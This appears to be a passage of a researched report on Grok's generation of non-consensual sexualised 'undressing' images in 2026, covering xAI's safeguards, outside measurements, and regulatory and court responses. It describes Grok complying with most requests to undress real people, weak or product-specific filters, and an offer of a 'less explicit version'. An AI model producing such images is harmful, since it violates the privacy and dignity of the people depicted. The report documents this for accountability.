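Each Grok product combines the image model with instructions, request checks and image filters, which xAI can set separately for the @Grok account, Grok in X and standalone Grok. If xAI adds a filter only to the @Grok account, the model can still make the same images, and a photograph sent through the app doesn't go through that filter. To protect a person in every product, xAI would have to retrain the model or put all requests through the same checks. In the January tests, pictures from the @Grok account became less revealing while the standalone products still made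 explicit ones, which fits a filter added only to the @Grok account.

The same limitation applies across companies, because removing one app leaves the other tools in place. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support fabricated intimate images, from training data and models to app stores, search engines and payment services. Some of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and people have produced tens of thousands of variants designed to make such images.

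Dedicated undressing sites were already popular before the Grok scandal. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. It also found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since 10 September. Perfect safeguards on Grok would therefore have removed undressing from a mainstream social network, where users could do it without looking for a special site, but would not have ended the practice.

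### What is public about Grok's safeguards

When the surge began, xAI's written rules did not mention undressing. Its acceptable use policy, in effect from 2 January 2025, banned privacy violations and pornographic likenesses (xAI, 2025), but a user could argue that a bikini edit of an adult was neither. The current policy, which the company issued as SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on 14 August and expressly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also bans altering a real person's image to show them in an intimate or sexual context, which covers far more than pornography.

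These policies govern users and do not describe what the software will refuse. xAI's published instructions to Grok give a little more information. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported in January that the instructions told Grok to assume good intent and that there were "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told Ars Technica that this made it "incredibly easy" for Grok to produce CSAM, because the chatbot can struggle to judge users' intent.

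xAI's safety frameworks mainly address dangers other than sexual images. In the version of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) described a "basic refusal policy" for requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm, and stronger safeguards against weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Six months later, after the scandal, xAI (2026) still did not include sexual images among its four main areas of risk, which were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

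Such frameworks usually deal with catastrophes, so the omission does not mean Grok had no image filters. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it screened both requests and results. But AI Forensics points out that xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to identifying risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images.

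None of these documents states which filters run on which Grok product, where xAI sets their thresholds or how often they fail, whereas OpenAI has published error rates. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, said in PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. A source with knowledge of xAI questioned whether it still used tools from two specialist suppliers, Thorn and Hive, to check for CSAM. Thorn told CNN that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond.

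### Technical difficulty or company choice?

Pfefferkorn also said that effective safeguards are "really difficult" to implement, because users keep finding ways around them even when a platform acts in good faith. The results from OpenAI and from Song and colleagues support her claim. This difficulty could well explain occasional failures, disputes over swimwear and the pictures that determined users obtain.

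This difficulty does not explain the flood of images in December and early January. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, so users did not need to get around any safeguards. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* reports that after an investigative report in May 2025, the @Grok account began to answer similar requests with "I can't help with that." It is unclear how consistently it refused. The person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that they often saw undressing requests from that spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one employee's estimate, but it suggests that xAI had months of warning.

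Siddiqui and colleagues also report, based on accounts from inside the companies, that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team's job was to address major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about image filters.

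Gold's source said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on Grok Imagine at a staff meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Around the same time, three senior employees announced they were leaving: Vincent Stark, head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led a safety team for model training, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Gold does not report their reasons, so the departures may be unrelated to Musk's complaints.

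Later claims are more direct, but they come from people in dispute with the company or speaking anonymously. The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's statement that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders. Musk publicly replied to former staff that "everyone's job is safety", as quoted in MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect abusive content.

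The products' behaviour is stronger evidence than any of these accounts. Within two weeks of the peak, revealing pictures had become much rarer on the @Grok account, so xAI could block many of them once it tried. In late January, Grok still complied with two thirds of Reuters' requests, while three rival chatbots refused every time. Failure on that scale is hard to blame on the limits of the technology. xAI also created some of the difficulty itself by allowing nudity of invented adults, which meant it had to tell them from real ones.

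## Did sexualised images become rarer during 2026?

Sexualised images became much rarer on the @Grok account in mid-January 2026. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether they became rarer across Grok as a whole, because standalone Grok continued to make them in private.

### The fall on the @Grok account

The best evidence of an improvement comes from two measurements by AI Forensics. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the first, for which the group collected 20,000 images that the @Grok account had posted at the request of about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. The group did not select the images by subject, but it warned that the collection was incomplete and that its conclusions applied only to those images.

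A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. It labelled 53% of the images as minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares, but a sample that small could be off by about ten percentage points, so the true share in minimal attire may have been somewhat above or below half.

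AI Forensics put the share below 10% in its second measurement, which covered 13 and 14 January. It did not publish the sample size, but the fall is too large to be due to chance unless the sample was tiny. Even if the sample had contained only 100 images, ten of them revealing, the true share would probably have been below 18%.

AI Forensics gave no figure for children in mid-January to compare with its first sample. In that sample, the model judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

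The number of new images fell, but older ones remained online. Most of the content was still on X when AI Forensics collected its first sample on 2 January.

### The subscriber limit or the block?

The share of sexualised images probably fell within about a week. In a sample that ran to 8 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65% of images as sexualised under a broader definition, so there is no sign of a large fall before then. X introduced the subscriber limit on 9 January, and The Telegraph had noticed the newly censored replies by 13 January. AI Forensics took its second sample after both changes. Daily shares for 9 to 12 January might have shown the effect of each change, but AI Forensics published none for those days.

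The limit could have lowered the share of revealing images by itself if subscribers had always requested them less often than free users did. According to AI Forensics, subscribers requested 22% of the account's images before the limit. If fewer than 10% of those images were revealing, at least 65% of free users' images would have had to be revealing to bring the overall figure to 53%. That is possible but unlikely, and Ashley St. Clair had the impression that many of the accounts targeting her were verified, which counts against it. AI Forensics could test this by comparing the two groups in its December sample, but it has not published such a comparison.

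A rough calculation shows how much each change may have contributed. It assumes that subscribers kept requesting as many images as before and that they had asked for the same kinds of images as everyone else.

| Situation | All images | Share revealing | Revealing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 January | 100 | 53% | 53 |
| Subscriber limit only | 22 | 53% | About 12 |
| Subscriber limit and the lower share of mid-January | 22 | Under 10% | About 2 |

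On these assumptions, the limit removed 78% of the revealing images, which was most of the total reduction of about 96%. The rest came from whatever lowered the share. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images fell significantly after the limit, but they give no figure for the following days.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Some people may have subscribed to keep using the tool, while some existing subscribers may have stopped once governments began to investigate. The craze may also have been fading anyway. New filters remain the most plausible reason for the lower share, since they fit both the speed of the fall and what The Telegraph saw, but the published data do not prove it.

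### Leotards and one-piece swimsuits

A week after X's statement, Conger and colleagues reported that the @Grok account "largely ignored" requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues did not count these pictures, so it is unclear how common they were.

X had not defined "revealing", so it could argue that a one-piece swimsuit was allowed. The woman in the picture would have little reason to care, because the account had still changed her clothes at someone else's request and posted the result where her followers could see it.

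These pictures also make the improvement harder to measure. AI Forensics gave underwear and bikinis as its examples of minimal attire, and an AI model applying that description might not count a leotard. If users switched to requests that still worked, a later count using the same definition would overstate the fall. This would not affect the figure for 13 and 14 January much unless users had already begun switching.

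### Why nobody could count the images from standalone Grok

Researchers could measure the @Grok account's output because it posted its images in public. Standalone Grok keeps results private by default, so outsiders can find examples but don't know how many other images users made. They therefore cannot work out what share of the images are sexualised, or whether that share is rising or falling. xAI had also said that it could not reliably count harmful deepfakes in standalone Grok.

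The 2,000 conversations that AI Forensics analysed in January do not show whether sexualised images became rarer, because the group had no comparable set from December, and users who share a conversation may differ from those who keep it private. The problem did continue. On 19 January, five days after X's statement, AI Forensics was still finding images and videos from Grok Imagine that showed people it suspected were minors.

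Some of the abuse may therefore have moved from the @Grok account to the app and website. Something similar seems to have happened after Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025, within about a week of the House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they used posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without either event. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums, and the increases lasted.

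Part of that growth may have had other causes. On one forum it began before the two events, and AI tools were improving throughout the period, which would raise deepfake activity without affecting other pornography. Grok's users also differed from members of a deepfake forum, who were already looking for such material. Many of Grok's users in January had probably joined a craze they saw in their feeds, and some would have lost interest once making the images took more effort. But they could easily switch to standalone Grok, which came from the same company and was free until March.

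### Grok Imagine becomes a paid product

Around 19 March, people without a subscription lost access to Grok Imagine. *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*, an article on the Israeli business news site CTech, collected complaints from X and Reddit. Users wrote that even new accounts were asked to subscribe and got no free pictures or videos. Paying users complained that xAI had also cut their quotas, in some cases by up to 80%.

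xAI made no official statement. The @Grok account told users that a problem with video quotas was a glitch, but its explanations had proved unreliable before. Better evidence comes from an xAI employee who confirmed on X that access was paid-only "in the near term", according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). LatestLY relied on a post of 23 March by X Daily News, an account that follows the platform, which gave growth in the number of users as the reason.

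The known facts fit a commercial reason for the paywall at least as well as they fit deepfakes and lawsuits, which some Reddit users plausibly suspected were the real reasons. Musk had said earlier that the tool would be free only for a limited time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported that on 25 March, after OpenAI decided to discontinue its video product Sora, he announced that xAI was "doubling down" on Grok Imagine. If xAI had considered the tool too dangerous for free users, it probably would not have promoted the next version two days after the paywall became widely known.

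Whatever the motive, the paywall mattered for safety because it closed the free route through the standalone app, which The Verge and CBS News had used in their January tests. Like the earlier limit, it restricted who could use the tool but not what it would make. Nobody has published figures on whether standalone Grok produced fewer sexualised images afterwards, and it is unclear whether the paywall was still in place at the end of the year.

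### A setting for people's own photographs

Also in March, X added an option that gave users some control over whether Grok could edit pictures they uploaded, though neither X nor xAI announced it. Users of the iPhone app noticed it over several days, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. Social Media Today describes it as a simple switch that appears when someone adds a picture or video to a post. In December, X had offered no way to opt out.

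X's switch for blocking Grok from editing a photograph covers little. Halder notes in *X Introduces Option to Block Grok From Editing Your Photos* that, according to the small print, it stops only the @Grok account from modifying the picture. The small print does not extend this to Grok in X or standalone Grok. The person who uploads the photograph also has to turn the switch on, so it does nothing for a woman whose picture someone else has posted, and she can use it for her own pictures only if she knows it exists.

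By March, the @Grok account was already supposed to refuse to put anyone into revealing clothing, with or without the switch. The switch therefore protects most against edits that the block did not clearly cover, such as the leotard pictures or changes that humiliate someone without showing more of their body.

### What reporters found in April and June

In April, NBC News searched for sexualised images and short videos of real people that Grok had made without their consent. According to NewsX, NBC found dozens that users had posted publicly on X within a month. In early January, the @Grok account had been posting thousands of sexualised images an hour, so NBC's finding is consistent with a large and lasting fall in publicly posted images. But the January figures are estimates of a total, while NBC counted only what its reporters found, so the real number for April could be far higher.

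In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, according to *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, adds that some of the material was stylised but some looked like real photographs or film. International Business Times UK reports that one video, which a user had shared on X, showed St. Clair dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

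After WIRED contacted the company, some of the material became unavailable, and X deleted some posts for breaking its rules. The company could evidently act on such pictures once alerted, but they had stayed online, on a site that xAI ran, until a journalist asked about them.

WIRED's findings are stronger evidence that xAI failed to remove images than that Grok was making new ones, because a picture on Grok.com in June could date from before the January restrictions. Dozens of examples are also too few to estimate the total, particularly as famous women are easier to search for by name than private individuals. Most victims in January were ordinary users. In Bouchaud's sample, only 6% of images showed a public figure whom the AI model could identify.

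WIRED also compared Grok with its rivals. ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude immediately blocked requests of this kind, while Grok's filters were much weaker, according to InternetUA. Google's Gemini refused one request but fulfilled another with a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, International Business Times UK reports. Gemini had refused every time in the Reuters test in January, which shows how much such comparisons depend on the requests that a tester chooses.

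InternetUA notes that the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had similarly seen no evidence by then that the new restrictions were effective.

### The second half of the year

*ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026), published on 1 October, reports the clearest test of Grok since xAI's usage policy banned undressing in August. The Guardian gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. Grok and ChatGPT did so. Gemini refused at first but later complied. Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature, which also makes it a poor comparison for Grok in WIRED's investigation.

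The Guardian gave Grok and ChatGPT another AI-generated picture and asked them to remove a woman's dress. Both declined, but Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which could include changing the dress to underwear. Young does not report whether Grok would have produced this version, and a separate filter might have blocked it. Still, the offer suggests that in October the chatbot refused nudity but treated underwear as an acceptable alternative.

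The woman in the picture was imaginary, so Grok's response did not break any promise about real people. Musk had said that Grok could show some nudity of imaginary adults, so the refusal was stricter than his standard required. The test cannot show what Grok would have done with a photograph of a real woman, or whether it would have recognised that she was real.

The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture on X of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It was unclear whether he had altered it himself or which software was used. X can therefore still carry such pictures even if Grok refuses to make them. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, told the newspaper that removing a woman's veil may not clearly break platforms' rules, "but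 it's still harmful". A count of people in minimal attire would not include such a picture.

AI Forensics' figure for 13 and 14 January appears to be the last published estimate of how many of the @Grok account's images were revealing. Virginia and Oregon sued the Musk companies on 23 November, but AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that their complaints rely heavily on journalists' accounts of the tool's launch and the backlash.

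xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence or SpaceXSI, answered that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It said that it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police, and it had sued users in at least three federal cases. The statement also said that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had no place on X or in Grok. The word "explicit" leaves room for a bikini edit, and the company offered no figures on how many requests Grok refused or how many images it removed.

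## Did regulators accept the restrictions?

The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three restored access within three weeks of X's statement of 14 January. Regulators in Britain, the European Union, Canada and the United States were not satisfied and opened or continued investigations. Most of those cases were still undecided in early December.

### The countries that lifted their blocks

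Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia announced a block the next day. At that point the subscriber limit was the only restriction X had announced. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January under its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. X had announced the edit block and the geoblock by then, but this evidently had not satisfied the Philippine government.

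Three countries that had blocked Grok restored access after direct commitments from xAI or X. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI undertook to remove specific tools that had raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures, and its communications regulator said it would keep monitoring the platform. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent its government a letter describing the steps it was taking against misuse. The ministry in charge called the decision conditional, so it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

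None of the three governments appears to have published a test of Grok before restoring access, so their decisions are not evidence that the safeguards worked. AI Forensics reported explicit pictures from standalone Grok the day before the Philippine decision, and CBS News published the results of its own tests six days before the Indonesian one. But CBS tested Grok through connections that appeared to be in Britain, Belgium and the United States. If X applied its geoblock in Southeast Asia, Grok could have refused a request in Jakarta that it accepted in London. The published tests therefore do not show that the three governments were wrong.

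These governments also had a practical reason to decide quickly, because a national block takes the whole chatbot away from everyone, including people who use it for homework or translation. A regulator can take months over an investigation because the service keeps running.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. On 15 January it welcomed X's new measures but said the investigation would continue. Ofcom was examining whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading on its platform, and whether it had removed them quickly. The January restrictions could help X show that it was now complying with the Online Safety Act, but not that it had complied in December.

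Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. It also planned its own tests of X and Grok in X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. These tests could answer questions that reporters' tests had left open, including whether the geoblock worked in Britain. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

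In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found that some accounts could, under specific conditions, see age-restricted pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. This fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. X corrected it immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any findings on them.

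As of its October update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision against X, and it planned to report again before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, the day of the CBS test. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

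The case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that these articles oblige X to assess and reduce the risks of its services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being among those risks. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. If so, X cannot repair that failure with later filters, because the duty applied before the launch.

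X may be in a weak position on this point. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Her article is a commentary summarising a forthcoming study, and it treats the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December.

In July, the Commission accepted measures from X, but these dealt with the infringements for which it had fined the company €120 million in late 2025, before the Grok case began (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

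### Why two regulators could not examine standalone Grok

A Commission spokesperson told CBS News that the case covered Grok's integration into X but not the standalone app, because the Digital Services Act regulates only certain "designated online platforms". The Commission designates platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X is one of them.

The boundary is hard to apply to the "Edit image" button. A user started on X and could post the result there, but xAI made the picture on a separate website. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed the risks either way. The Commission could accept this argument without regulating the app itself, by holding X responsible for the risks its button created.

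Ofcom's powers had a similar gap, for a different reason. The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter each other's content. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. Ofcom (2026) therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. It could investigate whether xAI used proper age checks to keep children away from pornography, and was considering doing so, but those rules do not address harm to the person in the picture. If a user posted the picture on X, Ofcom could examine how X dealt with it.

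Therefore, neither X's promises of 14 January nor the two best-known European investigations covered the product on which testers found the most explicit pictures.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent narrows this gap, because it applies whether or not a system belongs to a designated platform. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

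### Data protection authorities and American attorneys general

Data protection law avoids much of this difficulty because it applies when a company processes information about an identifiable person, such as a photograph of her face, whatever kind of service the company runs.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a narrower inquiry on 17 February, into X's Irish company and the use of Grok within X. It is examining, among other things, whether X carried out the impact assessment that EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The Commission is X's lead data protection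 regulator in the EU and can fine a company up to 4% of its global annual revenue, according to JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, two days after X's statement. He demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and gave it five days to confirm that it was taking action.

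A week later, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI, concerned that its new measures had not fully solved the problem. They wanted xAI to make Grok unable to produce such images, remove the existing ones, and act against the users responsible. They also asked for a way for X users to stop the @Grok account from editing their pictures. X added a switch in March that did roughly that, but did not say whether the letter was the reason. Neither letter was enforceable without a court, and some states later sued.

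| Authority | What it asked or demanded | Standalone Grok included? | Last known position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly | No | Open, with no provisional decision announced |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | No | Undecided |
| ICO | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards | Yes | No decision announced |
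| Irish Data Protection Commission | Whether X met its data protection duties when it used Grok | No | No decision announced |
| California's attorney general | An immediate stop, and confirmation within five days | Yes | No outcome of the investigation announced |

### What the Canadian investigation found

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, produced the most detailed public judgement of the restrictions. He was already investigating X Corp. when the scandal began. On 15 January he widened that investigation and opened a related one into xAI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026). His findings, published on 11 June, cover all three routes to Grok.

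The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that both companies had broken the law in two ways. First, they had used people's personal information without valid consent. A fabricated picture counts as personal information if it shows an identifiable person, and a sexualised one is so sensitive that it requires the person's express consent. The companies had no process for obtaining consent.

Second, a reasonable person would not consider the companies' use of the information appropriate. The Commissioner accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not one that could make sexualised deepfakes of people who had not agreed. Stronger safeguards before the launch could probably have prevented these deepfakes while leaving users with a working editor, at a comparable cost.

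The Commissioner acknowledged that checking the consent of everyone in a photograph might be impractical on a service like X. But he held that this did not reduce the companies' obligations, because their own design and release of the tool had created the difficulty. Since they could not check consent, they needed safeguards that effectively stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes. This standard is stricter than X's geoblock, which followed local law.

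#### The companies' account of January

The companies gave the Commissioner dates that differ from those in X's public statements. They said xAI had blocked sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people on the @Grok account on 8 January and extended the block to Grok in X and standalone Grok on 14 January, for all users.

If the first date is right, the block began at the same time as the subscriber limit and six days before X announced it. That would help explain why revealing pictures were already much rarer on the @Grok account when AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January. The second date is harder to believe, if it means the block worked, because CBS News got the standalone app to undress its reporter on 26 January. The companies' lawyers later gave 20 January as the date for worldwide safeguards and left out the app.

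The Commissioner considered the companies' response too slow, even by their own dates. They started their crisis procedure on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures. X Corp., however, wrote that the incident showed the "effectiveness" of its procedure for responding to such problems. It made this claim in its privacy assessment, which it updated in March to cover Grok Imagine, eight months after the model's release.

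#### The missing evidence

X Corp. told the Commissioner in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number, and the Commissioner objected that this left the number of remaining deepfakes unknown.

How much remained after the halving depends on the missing total. If X Corp. meant all sexualised images at the January peak, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated at about 273,000 a day, half would still be more than 136,000 a day. If it meant only posts that users had reported, the numbers could be very small. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. A halving is also a smaller improvement than AI Forensics' samples suggest for the @Grok account, perhaps because X Corp. counted different things or because its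 staff searched harder and so found more. xAI supplied no figures showing that its measures had worked on standalone Grok.

The Commissioner made five recommendations, and the companies rejected the one that would have taken effect immediately.

| Recommendation | Companies' response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on every product until they can demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Refused as unwarranted |
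| Set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems in new tools | Accepted |
| Provide a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on all three routes, with statistics | Accepted |
| Show within six months that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
| Report within three months on better user warnings, reporting systems and assessments | Accepted |

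Instead of a suspension, xAI described further safeguards. It said it had made Grok better at recognising and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and at detecting images of children. It was also testing a system that would give more weight to the context of a request.

xAI counted the Grok Imagine paywall among these measures, although it had not publicly given safety as the reason for it. Its description also shows that the paywall was incomplete. People without a subscription could no longer make pictures or videos in the Imagine section of standalone Grok, but they could still make a limited amount of content in the ordinary chat.

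The Commissioner found the new safeguards encouraging but noted that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. He pointed to the companies' own statements that the measures "will improve" detection and that one of them "aims to improve" prevention over time. He therefore upheld the complaint and recorded it as unresolved.

He could not force the companies to suspend Grok Imagine. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he called for stronger powers to make companies follow such recommendations. The companies promised him quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards and removal systems worked. The six-month deadlines run from the day he published his findings and fall on 11 December.

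### Promises, demonstrations and data

The Philippines and Indonesia restored access on the basis of commitments from the companies. The governments could hold the companies to these commitments, and the threat of another block gave the companies a reason to keep them. But the commitments are not evidence of how the software behaves. X's assurance to the Irish minister Niamh Smyth, for example, did not hold up in the CBS test.

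The European Commission gave some weight to demonstrations. When CBS presented its results, the Commission's spokesperson replied that this was "precisely why" it had opened an investigation. A regulator can also use such evidence to close an issue. Ofcom found a specific fault concerning age-restricted pornography, X changed the service, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside. No regulator has publicly reported a similar check for undressing.

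Showing that a safeguard works takes far more testing than showing that it fails. If an auditor makes 300 varied requests to undress people in photographs and Grok refuses them all, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. The auditor would need to test the @Grok account, Grok in X and standalone Grok separately, since each can have different filters. They would also need to repeat the tests after any major change to the model.

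Canada's Commissioner asked for data of this sort, some of it from an independent auditor. An auditor matters because a company that counts its own violations also decides what counts as one. If X Corp. does not treat a bikini edit as a violation, its count could fall to zero while Grok continued to make such edits. The companies promised quarterly statistics to the Commissioner, not to the public, and none appear to have been published by early December.

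## What happened when the measures were argued in court?

On 26 March 2026, a judge in Amsterdam ruled that xAI and X had not shown that their January measures worked, and ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands. This appears to be the only court decision so far on whether the restrictions were effective. In the United States, private individuals, a city and two states have also sued over Grok's images, but their claims about its safeguards are still allegations.

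### Why Offlimits sued

Offlimits received a surge of reports after the editing feature launched and concluded that regulators were acting too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 4 February, it demanded that the companies stop Grok from making and spreading CSAM and undressed pictures of real people who had not consented. It got no reply and began summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge can issue urgent orders based on a provisional view of the facts.

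The three defendants were xAI, X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in the European Economic Area and Britain. They argued that the judge should not hear the case because Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate. The judge replied that the defendants had answered Offlimits's letter only after being served with the summons. Offlimits could also sue on behalf of victims without naming any of them, because it was acting in the public interest and did not ask for damages.

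### The companies' account and Offlimits's test

The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted such images. They cited the filters against sexualised images of children, in place from 4 January, and the worldwide safeguards for real people, in place from 20 January. At the hearing they also cited the subscriber limit, which they said had ended anonymous image-making through the @Grok account.

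The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests had still produced both kinds of image, and the lawyers asked which account, tool and requests it had used. Later that day, Offlimits tested Grok again. Grok turned a photograph of a real person into a video that put the person in a sexualised context. It also made pictures of an invented girl whom Offlimits described as about 14. Offlimits sent the companies examples on 11 March and told them such images were easy to make with both free and paid accounts.

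Cyprus Mail calls this a "courtroom demonstration", but the hearing was on 12 March and Offlimits supported its account with screenshots. It also submitted a Guardian article from 16 January. The newspaper's reporters had turned photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis and been able to post such material on X.

Both tests produced videos, and in its statement of 14 January X had promised only to block edited images. A difference between the filters for pictures and those for videos could explain the results. But the results would still contradict the letter in which the lawyers denied that Grok could make intimate "imagery" of real people without their consent, because they made no exception for video.

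### How the judge weighed the evidence

The judge doubted the companies' account even before considering Offlimits's test. The companies said Grok could not make CSAM, but also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They did not explain why the measures of 4 and 20 January apparently left out the standalone app.

The companies had repeated Offlimits's requests and reported that Grok in X refused them. The judge did not think this removed the doubt, partly because the companies had not tested any requests that mentioned a child's age. They said the law prohibited such tests, but without that testing they had little basis for claiming that Grok could never produce CSAM. Their repeat test also covered only Grok in X, while Offlimits may have used standalone Grok, a weakness the judgment does not discuss.

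Offlimits's video was the most important evidence. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking whether the person shown had consented, or that this involved processing personal data. The judge therefore held, provisionally, that the video violated the person's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The judge found it plausible that Grok still helped people make undressed images without consent.

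The judge also remarked that Grok made the video on the day the companies sent their denial, but the judgment elsewhere dates that letter to 6 March, three days before the video. The mistake makes little difference, because the companies maintained their denial throughout the case.

The evidence on CSAM was weaker. One of the pictures was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and nobody could establish the age of the person shown because that person was not real. The judge did not decide whether the picture was illegal and held only that doubts about the safeguards remained.

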